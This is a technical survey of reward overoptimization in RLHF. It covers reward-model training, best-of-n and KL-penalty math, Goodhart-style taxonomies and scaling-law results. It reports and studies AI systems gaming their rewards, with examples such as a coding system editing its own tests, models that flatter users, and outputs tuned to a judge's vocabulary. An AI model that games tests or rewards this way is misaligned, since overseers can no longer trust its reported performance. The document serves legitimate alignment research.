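# Reward overoptimization: one failure or several, and which fix works on which

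## How a learned reward is optimized and how it can mislead

Developers train a language model to raise a score that stands in for the quality of its answers. Reward overoptimization occurs when, past some point in training, the score keeps rising while the quality stalls or falls. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, and paying people to judge every answer in a training run would cost too much.

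The wider technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2026) textbook of the same name describes three steps. Developers teach a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences to train a reward model, and then optimize the language model against that reward model. Current training adds further stages, such as practice on mathematics and code with checkable answers, but RLHF remains the main tool for qualities like tone and helpfulness that no program can check.

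### Training a reward model from comparisons

An annotator sees a prompt x and two answers to it, and picks the better one. That is much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. To turn such choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

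P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The reward model is normally a pretrained language model with a small added layer that outputs one number, the learned score r̂. The difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the first. That chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first answer leads by 1, and 88% when it leads by 2. For each comparison, training lowers the loss −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so most of the learning comes from pairs the reward model ranks wrongly.

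Preference comparisons determine only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no predicted preference. A reward of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and anyone comparing two reward models must first put them on a common scale.

### Why experiments use a gold reward

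The learned score r̂ is a proxy reward for true quality r, and its error on an answer is e = r̂ − r. To observe overoptimization, a researcher has to measure both r̂ and r at many points along a run, precisely enough to detect small changes. Measuring r this way with human judges takes a very large number of labels.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its score as the true reward and called it the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold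 model, which was not used in the optimization. They also shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting language model's average score was zero.

The gold reward in this setup is only assumed to be true. Gao and colleagues note that the setup misses a second kind of error, the mismatch between what labellers choose and what people actually want. Their example is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the average of two gold models and checks it against language-model judges from an unrelated family. The judges agreed with the gold reward on 85.4% and 86.4% of 444 test pairs, and the two gold models agreed with each other on 91.4%. That is enough agreement to detect large effects, but a small change in gold reward could still be an error in the gold models. Where answers can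 be checked, researchers can use correctness as the gold reward.

### Best-of-n

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which changes no weights. The system draws n answers from the language model, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score.

Researchers treat a language model as a policy, a probability distribution over answers, and call the model before optimization the reference policy, π_ref. Best-of-n produces a new policy π, and the usual measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

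KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from π

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 3 nats, an answer sampled from the new policy is typically about 20 times as probable under that policy as under the old one.

For best-of-n there is a neat formula. Rank all possible answers by proxy reward and let u, between 0 and 1, be an answer's percentile among the reference policy's answers. For a single draw u is uniform. For the best of n draws its density is n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio between the new policy and the old. The KL divergence is then the average of log n + (n−1)·log u under that density, and since the average of log u is −1/n, the result is

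KL = log n − (n−1)/n

That comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Going further takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues needed n = 60,000 to reach about 10 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers quote it as exact. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. However large n grows, best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps rising without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, which is usually true for long free-form answers but not for yes-or-no questions.

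A reward model that tests well can still mislead. Suppose a flaw makes it score one answer in a thousand above all the others, and that those answers are bad. Only about 0.2% of random test pairs would contain such an answer, so the flaw would barely lower measured accuracy. But best-of-4 would return one of these bad answers 0.4% of the time, best-of-64 would do so 6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 would do so 63% of the time.

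### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The other method changes the model's weights. The model writes answers, the proxy scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. To stop the policy from wandering off, developers usually subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy. For a given prompt, the objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

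E[r̂(y)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over answers drawn from π, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind.

The objective has an exact solution. Define a distribution π* by multiplying each answer's reference probability by exp(r̂(y)/λ) and dividing by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. A line of algebra turns the objective into −λ·KL(π ‖ π*) + λ·log Z. The second term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. So the best policy is π* itself:

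π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/λ)

Writing r̂ as r + e splits the exponential into exp(r(y)/λ)·exp(e(y)/λ). Quality r and error e enter in the same way, and the objective has no term that separates them.

If the one-in-a-thousand flaw from the earlier example adds 5 units of reward and all the other answers score alike, flawed answers rise from 0.1% of the output to about 1% with λ = 2, 13% with λ = 1, and 96% with λ = 0.5. Real training only approximates this solution, because algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) take many small steps and developers stop them at some point. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their runs and tracked the KL divergence as it grew.

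Liu and colleagues describe the general problem statistically. Developers measure a reward model's accuracy on one distribution of answers, but optimization then produces a different one. Low average error on the first distribution is weak evidence of low error on the second, because optimization favors answers with large positive e.

### A gap, a plateau and a fall

Three different observations go by the name of overoptimization, and they do not imply one another.

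A gap between average proxy reward and average gold reward is the weakest evidence of trouble. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the clearest example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The gap is there from the start, yet the two rewards rank every answer identically, so best-of-n does no harm. The size of the gap also depends on the proxy's units and zero point, which are arbitrary. A growing gap on a fixed common scale is more informative, but gold reward may still be improving steadily. Gao and colleagues analyze a proxy that equals gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Optimization then selects partly for answers whose noise happens to be high, so gold reward keeps rising, but more slowly than proxy reward.

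In a plateau, gold reward stops improving while proxy reward keeps rising. Wang, Du and colleagues measured one by training small language models, of roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters, against proxies for 600 steps. In the run they describe in most detail, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. Their capture index is 1 minus the gold gain divided by the proxy gain. An index of 0 means gold reward rose as much as proxy reward, 1 means it did not rise at all, and anything above 1 means it fell. The index was 0.07 at step 50 of that run, and its average at the end of training ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 across four pairings of policy and proxy. Because the index measures gains from the start of a run, it understates the problem late in training, when proxy reward still rises but gold reward does not.

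It is less clear whether a plateau is stable. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a looser penalty, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 under two tighter penalties. The evidence is weak because each tighter setting was run only once. In some cases, gold reward may plateau only because a penalty or an early stop prevented it from falling.

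A fall in gold reward is an actual loss of quality, and it can follow more than one pattern. In the textbook pattern, gold reward rises before it falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows this in models trained to satisfy medical grading checklists. The gold score, measured on a different set of medical questions, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy rose to 72%. The final gap was 44 points, so gold ended at about 28%, a modest loss. The same kind of run on science questions lost 22 points. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that best-of-n can also produce this pattern, with gold reward rising and then falling as n grows.

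But quality can also drop from the start of training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, accuracy fell from 50% to 44% to 33% at steps 15, 30 and 45 while the proxy reward rose. The test set had only 84 questions, so the drop amounts to 14 answers, but the finished model also lost 43 percentage points on 320 questions. The early decline happened at a KL divergence below 0.01 nats, a tiny fraction of what best-of-4 can reach. Quality can therefore fall even at a small KL divergence if training moves the model straight toward an error.

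*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under fairly general conditions the curve for best-of-n has at most one turning point. It can therefore take four shapes: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or decline from the first step. The paper calls the rise and fall inevitable, which overstates its theorem, because the theorem also allows steady improvement. The shape depends on how the proxy's errors relate to true quality. Researchers have also fitted curves to the rise and fall, with coefficients that change smoothly with the size of the reward model.

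### Overoptimization and reward hacking

Reward hacking is any way of gaining reward that the designer did not intend, such as a coding system editing the tests meant to check its work. Overoptimization of a learned reward is one case of it, and Gao and colleagues classify it that way. Wahi describes another case, in which a change to a system's prompt copied an automated judge's preferred vocabulary and raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model's weights did not change, and the system got no better at identifying defects.

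The terminology is not settled. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat overoptimization, specification gaming and several other terms as synonyms or as closely related. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for training and "specification gaming" for models in use. Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking more strictly, requiring true reward to fall. By that definition, a run whose true reward levels off without falling involves no hacking, even if two thirds of its proxy gain brings no improvement in true reward.

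Overfitting is a different problem. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert notes that an overoptimized model does improve at the proxy, even on new prompts, and that the fault lies in the proxy.

Lambert calls it an open research question which errors in the process produce which failures. Wang, Tian and colleagues propose that the failures share one cause, which is that a reward model compresses many human aims into one number and strong optimization exploits whatever the compression lost. Different faults could also produce the same curve, such as lucky errors among similar answers, a shift to a worse kind of answer, or bad scores on unfamiliar answers. A fix for one of them might then do nothing for the others.

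## Ways of dividing the problem, and the case for leaving it whole

The best-known attempt to sort these failures starts from Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, later argued that the law covers at least four separate mechanisms and suggested mitigations for each. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave the mechanisms simple formal models. The paper's "metric" corresponds to the proxy reward r̂, and its "goal" to true quality r.

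### Four Goodhart effects

Noise alone can cause the regressional effect, as with the independent, normally distributed error that Gao and colleagues analyzed. If quality and error both have mean zero and equal variance, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. A higher-scoring answer still has higher expected quality, so Garrabrant advises continuing to pick the top score and looking for a proxy that tracks the goal more closely. A second proxy with independent errors can also provide an unbiased estimate of the result. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

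An extremal effect occurs when optimization reaches cases where the old relationship between r̂ and r no longer holds. The learned relationship may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the process may change, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can measure. In Garrabrant's example, proxy and goal are correlated, but every possible option lies inside a circle centered on zero. Moderate selection on the proxy also raises the goal, but extreme selection ends at the point on the circle where the proxy is greatest and the goal is zero. Garrabrant proposes limiting optimization through either regularization or quantilization, which means picking at random from the top few percent of options.

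These two pieces of advice conflict, which is the best practical reason for dividing the problem. If the error is only noise, stopping short of the top score lowers quality with no benefit, but if the top scores come from cases where the scoring has broken down, taking the top score may be the worst choice.

A causal effect occurs when an action raises the metric directly rather than by advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can raise a pupil's grade by rewriting it, without teaching the pupil anything. Garrabrant's test is whether the effect disappears when one only selects among cases and never intervenes to produce a high score. The remedy is to select without intervening, or to work out the causal structure before intervening. The causal category is awkward to apply to a language model that writes single answers, because best-of-n only selects among the reference policy's answers,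 and the exact solution of training with a KL penalty only reweights them. It fits better when a system can act on its surroundings, like a coding agent that edits its own tests.

In the adversarial effect, another agent with different goals exploits the metric. Garrabrant suggested little defense beyond keeping the metric secret, and doubted that this would work against a superintelligent adversary. Manheim and Garrabrant also count as adversarial a case that looks a lot like RLHF, in which a regulator gives an agent an incentive tied to the metric, and the agent's optimization then worsens a regressional effect or creates an extremal one. The categories therefore overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that they often occur together. For a fixed reward model, the regressional and extremal effects explain most of the overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues drew on the taxonomy to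 interpret their curves.

### Sorting by the flaw or by the target

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and sorted the failures by the mistake in the reward. In a misweighting error, the proxy counts the right things in the wrong proportions. In an ontological error, it uses the wrong measurement for the right concept. The designers of a traffic simulation, for example, wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed, and a capable controller learned to block a slip road so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. In a scope error, the proxy covers only part of what matters, such as one stretch of road.

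True reward fell in one of the four misweighting cases, three of the four ontological cases and the only scope case. That might mean wrong measurements are more dangerous than wrong weightings, but nine hand-written rewards are too few to tell. The result may also depend on the agent, since Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often earned higher proxy reward but lower true reward.

Learned rewards can contain the same mistakes. A reward model might give too much weight to length, or treat a confident tone as a sign of correctness. A developer who knows about the mistake still can't tell from that alone which answers will become more common under training.

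Other classifications divide failures by what the system exploits. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from environments with bugs or missing constraints. Developers must revise the reward in the first case and repair the environment in the second, though the boundary between the two is "necessarily fuzzy". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists four mechanisms: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the execution environment, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. Overoptimization of a learned reward is only the first of these, so the list doesn't show whether it can be divided further.

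*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) pairs each failure with a cause and a mitigation. It attributes overoptimization to proxy reward error and lists early stopping as one remedy. It attributes length hacking to reward model bias, with length normalization as the remedy. But reward model bias is a form of proxy reward error, so the two causes aren't separate.

### A working split into three

From here on, this report examines a split that applies only to learned rewards. The split groups answers into modes, which are recognizable kinds of answer such as a refusal, a worked proof or a flattering reply.

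Within-mode exploitation occurs when optimization favors the answers that the reward model overrates among answers of the same kind. Wrong mode selection occurs when optimization shifts probability to a worse kind of answer because the reward model misjudges how the kinds compare. Out-of-distribution reward error is the reward model's error on answers that its training data hardly covers.

This is a working decomposition, not an established standard. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) also has three categories, but they are model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization. Only the last clearly corresponds to a category here, out-of-distribution error. The Goodhart taxonomy matches more closely. In its terms, within-mode exploitation is often regressional and out-of-distribution error is extremal, but wrong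 mode selection has no single equivalent.

### Where the change in gold reward comes from

Simple algebra separates movement between modes from movement inside them. For a given prompt, let π(m) be the total probability that a policy gives to mode m, and let r̄_π(m) be the mean gold reward of its answers in that mode. The policy's average gold reward is then Σπ(m)·r̄_π(m), and the change from the reference policy is

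Δr = Σπ(m)·r̄_π(m) − Σπ_ref(m)·r̄_ref(m)

Adding and subtracting Σπ(m)·r̄_ref(m) gives

Δr = Σ(π(m) − π_ref(m))·r̄_ref(m) + Σπ(m)·(r̄_π(m) − r̄_ref(m))

The first sum, the between-mode part, is the change that would have occurred if the mix of modes had changed but the answers within each mode had stayed the same. The second sum is the within-mode part. Demographers use the same algebra to work out whether a country's death rate rose because people became less healthy or because the population got older.

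The identity uses only averages, so it also holds with the proxy reward r̂ or the error e in place of r. For example, a model might give direct answers 80% of the time and refuse 20% of the time. Its direct answers have an average gold reward of 0.6 and an average proxy reward of 0.6, while its refusals average 0.2 and 0.8. After training, the model refuses half the time. Its direct answers now average 0.66 on gold reward and 0.9 on proxy reward, and the averages for refusals are unchanged.

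| Change in | Between modes | Within modes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | +0.06 | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Gold reward | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Error | +0.18 | +0.12 | +0.30 |

The whole loss of gold reward comes from the extra refusals. But there is also within-mode exploitation, since the direct answers gained five times as much proxy reward as gold reward. Someone who saw only the totals would miss both facts.

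The identity is exact, but its two parts depend on how researchers define the modes. Wahi works through a toy model with five possible answers, whose true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. With one flawed proxy, best-of-n raises the average true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10 as it selects the last answer more and more often. If each answer counts as its own mode, the mean within a mode can't change, so the whole loss is between modes. If all five answers form one mode, the whole loss is within it. Researchers therefore need to define the modes before they see the results, preferably by a rule that another team could apply.

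The split also depends on the choice of weights. The derivation could have added and subtracted Σπ_ref(m)·r̄_π(m) instead, which would make the gold figures in the refusal example −0.138 and +0.048. The total and the signs would stay the same, but because the sizes of the two parts change, small differences between them are weak evidence. And when a mode is so rare in the reference policy that no sample contains it, nobody can estimate r̄_ref(m).

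The distinction can still be useful with real data. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models rewarded for passing unit tests, some of which accepted wrong programs. Training compared several programs for each task and reinforced the ones that passed. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was wrong. Even so, training changed how often the existing kinds of wrong program appeared, but not what those programs looked like. That resembles movement between modes whose contents stay fixed. Leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, while performance on held-out tests differed by only 0.20 points. The analysis of error types was exploratory and covers only the length of training used in the experiment.

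### Why the three can overlap

Out-of-distribution error explains why a score is wrong, while within-mode exploitation and wrong mode selection describe where probability went. A single failure can therefore involve out-of-distribution error and either of the other two.

| | Training data has many similar answers | Training data has few or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Movement within a mode** | Best-of-n returns the ordinary essay with the luckiest scoring error | Essays grow far longer than any that annotators compared |
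| **Movement between modes** | Annotators liked agreement, so flattery replaces correction | A canned template that annotators never saw scores well and spreads |

Published categories also overlap. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, describes models that refuse harmless requests and models that fall back on a high-scoring template whatever the input. A single response can show more than one of its failure types. So it makes little sense to divide overoptimization into an out-of-distribution share and a wrong-mode-selection share that must add up to 100%.

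### The case for a single phenomenon

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, need only one definition. Write J(π) for a policy's average reward. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which is the better job. If the proxy also rewards cleaning the bedroom, it is unhackable, because it never scores a worse job above a better one.

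Few such safe simplifications remain once policies can be stochastic. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every stochastic policy is allowed and neither reward is constant, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. A proxy can rank individual answers correctly and still misrank policies that mix them. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0. Always giving B earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1.5. Giving A 60% of the time and C otherwise earns 1.2 on both, which is a higher true reward but a lower proxy reward.

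The definition does not mention modes or training data, and it applies well beyond reward models. Skalse and colleagues call the line between tampering with a reward signal and gaming it "somewhat imprecise", since a reward function could in principle penalize tampering like any other behavior. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts the definition to learned simulators, where two models of how the world responds rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) restates a rival definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which relies on correlation under the reference policy and also describes a single failure.

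This broad definition also covers errors that do no harm. The proxy for A, B and C is hackable, yet best-of-n would use it without harm, because it always returns the best answer drawn. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyzes policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, and proves that errors on answers with very low initial probability hardly affect the outcome. Some errors even help. Answers with middling proxy reward can keep their probability for a very long time, so a proxy that underrates mediocre answers can speed up learning. Since the definition covers harmful, harmless and helpful errors alike, the fact that harmful errors fit it doesn't show that they share a cause.

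The survey by Wang and colleagues proposes a shared cause, the compression of many human aims into one number, which it calls the Proxy Compression Hypothesis (PCH). After compression, very different answers can get the same score, including a valid proof and a fabricated one, and optimization favors whichever is easier to produce. Over repeated rounds, the policy and the evaluator also adapt to each other and can develop shared blind spots. The survey derives four levels of exploitation from this account: exploiting surface features such as padding, faking reasoning, manipulating the judge, and tampering with tests or logs. Overoptimization results from the first two levels combined.

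This view is attractive because it explains why so many fixes seem partial. If padding and flattery are both easy ways to get a high score, a penalty on padding leaves flattery untouched. But every scalar reward compresses something, so the hypothesis doesn't predict which failure a given run will produce. It also has trouble explaining errors that come from plain noise. Wang and colleagues trace compression to limited model capacity, binary checking of outcomes and short context windows. A reward model with none of those limits would still make random errors if it learned from too few comparisons.

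The PCH paper's account of remedies is less unified than its account of causes. It sorts mitigations by whether they reduce compression, restrain optimization or deal with co-adaptation. It also argues that simple penalties can fix superficial flattery, but that a model building whole arguments around a user's beliefs needs something more complex. Someone could fully accept PCH and still need to know which failure had occurred before choosing a fix.

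### Three tests of a real separation

The unified view and the three-way split can be compared on evidence. Two failures are separate in a useful sense if they have different causes and observable signs, and if some remedy helps one but not the other.

The essay *confusion around the term reward hacking* applies a similar standard to a different pair of failures. The first is training that reinforces unwanted behavior through a faulty reward. The second is "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task described in its instructions. A faulty reward can reinforce flattery without any cheating on a task, and training on documents about reward hacking can produce cheating without a faulty reward. Repairing every reward function would therefore still leave some task gaming.

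To test for a distinct cause, an experimenter should change one source of error and hold the rest fixed. Wahi's toy model does this by keeping the same five answers and starting policy but using a second proxy, whose largest error is on a common but worthless answer. True reward then falls from the start instead of rising first. This shows that the location of an error can change the true-reward curve, but not that a given curve has only one possible cause.

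A distinct signature has to be visible in something other than the curve of average reward. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) looked for one in the reward model's internal representations, using a second model, the auditor, to classify answers as genuine or exploitative. On a coding task, 2 genuine answers and 303 exploits had rewards above 0.85, so reward alone could hardly separate the two kinds, but the internal representations separated them clearly. As training went on, the exploitative group grew to 42% of outputs on that task and 26% on a test of flattery, while the rest of the distribution did not shift in the same way. This looks like movement between modes, although the auditor's boundary defines the modes.

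The remedy test is the most useful in practice and the easiest to misread. Early stopping limits every kind of overoptimization, so its success is not evidence about whether the kinds differ. A remedy that fails on one kind may have been poorly tuned. The informative result is a crossover, in which each of two remedies repairs a failure that the other does not, with both tuned equally well and compared at the same distance from the reference policy. The auditing study argues for half of such a result. A KL penalty restrains the whole distribution, including the good answers, whereas the auditor suppresses only the answers it flags. The other half would be a failure that the KL penalty repairs and the auditor does not.

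## What scaling studies measured, and what one curve cannot show

Most evidence on overoptimization comes from plots of gold reward against distance from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues were the first to fit formulas to these plots. They linked the two coefficients in each formula to different causes and calculated that fresh human feedback, a common remedy, should help with only one of those causes. This was an early argument for matching fixes to causes, but it relies on assumptions that they stated and did not test.

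### Two formulas for the rise and fall

In the main runs, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters answered a broad range of instructions. Each proxy was trained on 90,000 comparisons made by the gold model. Gao and colleagues measured distance as d = √KL. The square root is a natural choice because, if scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of n draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. The KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n, so the top score rises in proportion to √KL.

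With R as the gain in gold reward over the starting model, two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes gold reward rise faster, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. Some calculus gives the rest of each curve:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
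| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted gold reward up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it must be wrong near that point. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) solves that problem but gave much worse predictions at larger distances. Gao and colleagues never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, although it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

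Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n to improve gold reward, and also to reduce it. A small, targeted change to a policy can alter its behavior a lot, while a large change that is irrelevant to both rewards still raises KL. Comparing runs at equal KL is therefore fair only if they use the same optimization method. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

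### What changed the curves and what did not

Larger reward models did better. For best-of-n, both coefficients, α and β, changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size and vary only β.

Training on more comparisons also raised gold reward, but the coefficients followed no clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change gold reward, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it considerably.

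Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence that stronger policies don't exploit a reward model more.

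The result on the KL penalty bears most directly on remedies. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and found that, at any given KL distance from the starting policy, penalized runs earned more proxy reward but no more gold reward. A stronger penalty limited the damage only by making the policy settle at a shorter distance, as stopping the run early would have done. They tested one policy size and one reward model size, and warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings.

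### Reading the coefficients as causes

Independent, normally distributed noise alone would make the gold line less steep than the proxy line, but would never bend it down. Gao and colleagues therefore used the difference between the proxy's slope and α to measure regressional Goodhart. They expected extremal Goodhart to cause most of the bend, as optimized answers move away from the reward model's training data, so they attributed β mainly to it. On this reading, larger reward models have a smaller β because they are more reliable on unfamiliar answers.

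The reading is plausible, but the curves don't establish it. A fall in gold reward shows only that the simple noise model is wrong somewhere, and Gao and colleagues acknowledged that noise with a different distribution could also cause the fall. They expected causal Goodhart to look just like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, so α could already combine two causes. For reinforcement learning, α is the gold reward at d = 1 rather than a slope, and its size relative to β changes if one measures KL in bits instead of nats.

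### What fresh rounds of feedback should repair

Developers often collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to work out what this should achieve. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and adds

(d/k)·(α − β log(d/k))

to gold reward. Multiplying by k and expanding the logarithm gives

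R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit of splitting the run into rounds is therefore β·d·log k. Because this depends on β and not α, new feedback should counter extremal Goodhart but not whatever α captures, including plain noise. Few papers from the period make such predictions about separate remedies.

The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues said that both assumptions needed checking, and that the formula must fail once the rounds become very short. Oddly, the formula also implies that if each round runs to its own peak, the total gain is proportional to the number of rounds, so forty rounds yield forty times the gain of one.

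The final formula also undermines the original interpretation of the coefficients. It has the same form as the original formula, with α + β log k in place of α, so fitting the usual curve to the whole process would give the same β and a larger α. Under the original interpretation, this would mean that fresh feedback had reduced regressional Goodhart, which the derivation rules out.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later tested repeated rounds of RLHF directly, running four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a distance of about 200 nats and ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. However, improvement slowed after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after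 the fourth.

The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Part of that benefit comes from having more data. But reward models trained only on the latest round, with no increase in data, also prevented the collapse, so it helps to collect comparisons on the current policy's answers.

Neither assumption held up well. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, which suggests that the coefficients were changing. The most reliable method restarted every round from the original model, so distances did not accumulate across rounds. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, early overoptimization was hard to undo, and average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. These results show that the benefit of new feedback depends on choices the formula leaves out, but they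 aren't a clean test of the formula, because each round ran for 6,000 steps instead of stopping after a short distance.

### Similar curves without a reward model

Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. The models wrote summaries, and GPT-4 judged how often they beat the summaries in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. Under loose KL limits, most runs did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

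The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form that fitted best-of-n in the earlier experiment, had a similar error. Rafailov and colleagues also warned that the causes might differ from those in ordinary RLHF, because these methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

### How much gain the data can support

The early studies left open how far a developer can safely optimize with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answered with a law for the achievable gain in gold reward. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain grows roughly as

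√(min{log M, K})

The KL budget K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons M. If K is smaller than log M, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use all the information in the data. Moving further than log M brings no reliable improvement, because the policy has already used that information.

The law comes from a deliberately simple model. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy chooses among suitable answers without any information about their rewards. Aouad and colleagues proved that no method, however it uses the comparisons, can gain more than

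σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two parts. The first limits a policy's gain to √(2K) standard deviations of gold reward when it moves K nats from a starting point that contains no information about reward. Moving 2 nats can therefore raise gold reward by at most 2 standard deviations, and moving 8 nats by at most 4.

The second part bounds how much the policy can gain from M comparisons. These involve at most 2M different answers, of which an average of 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside the data has an expected gain of zero. At best, the policy finds the best suitable answer in the data. That answer is the highest of about 2pM normal draws, so it lies at most about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean.

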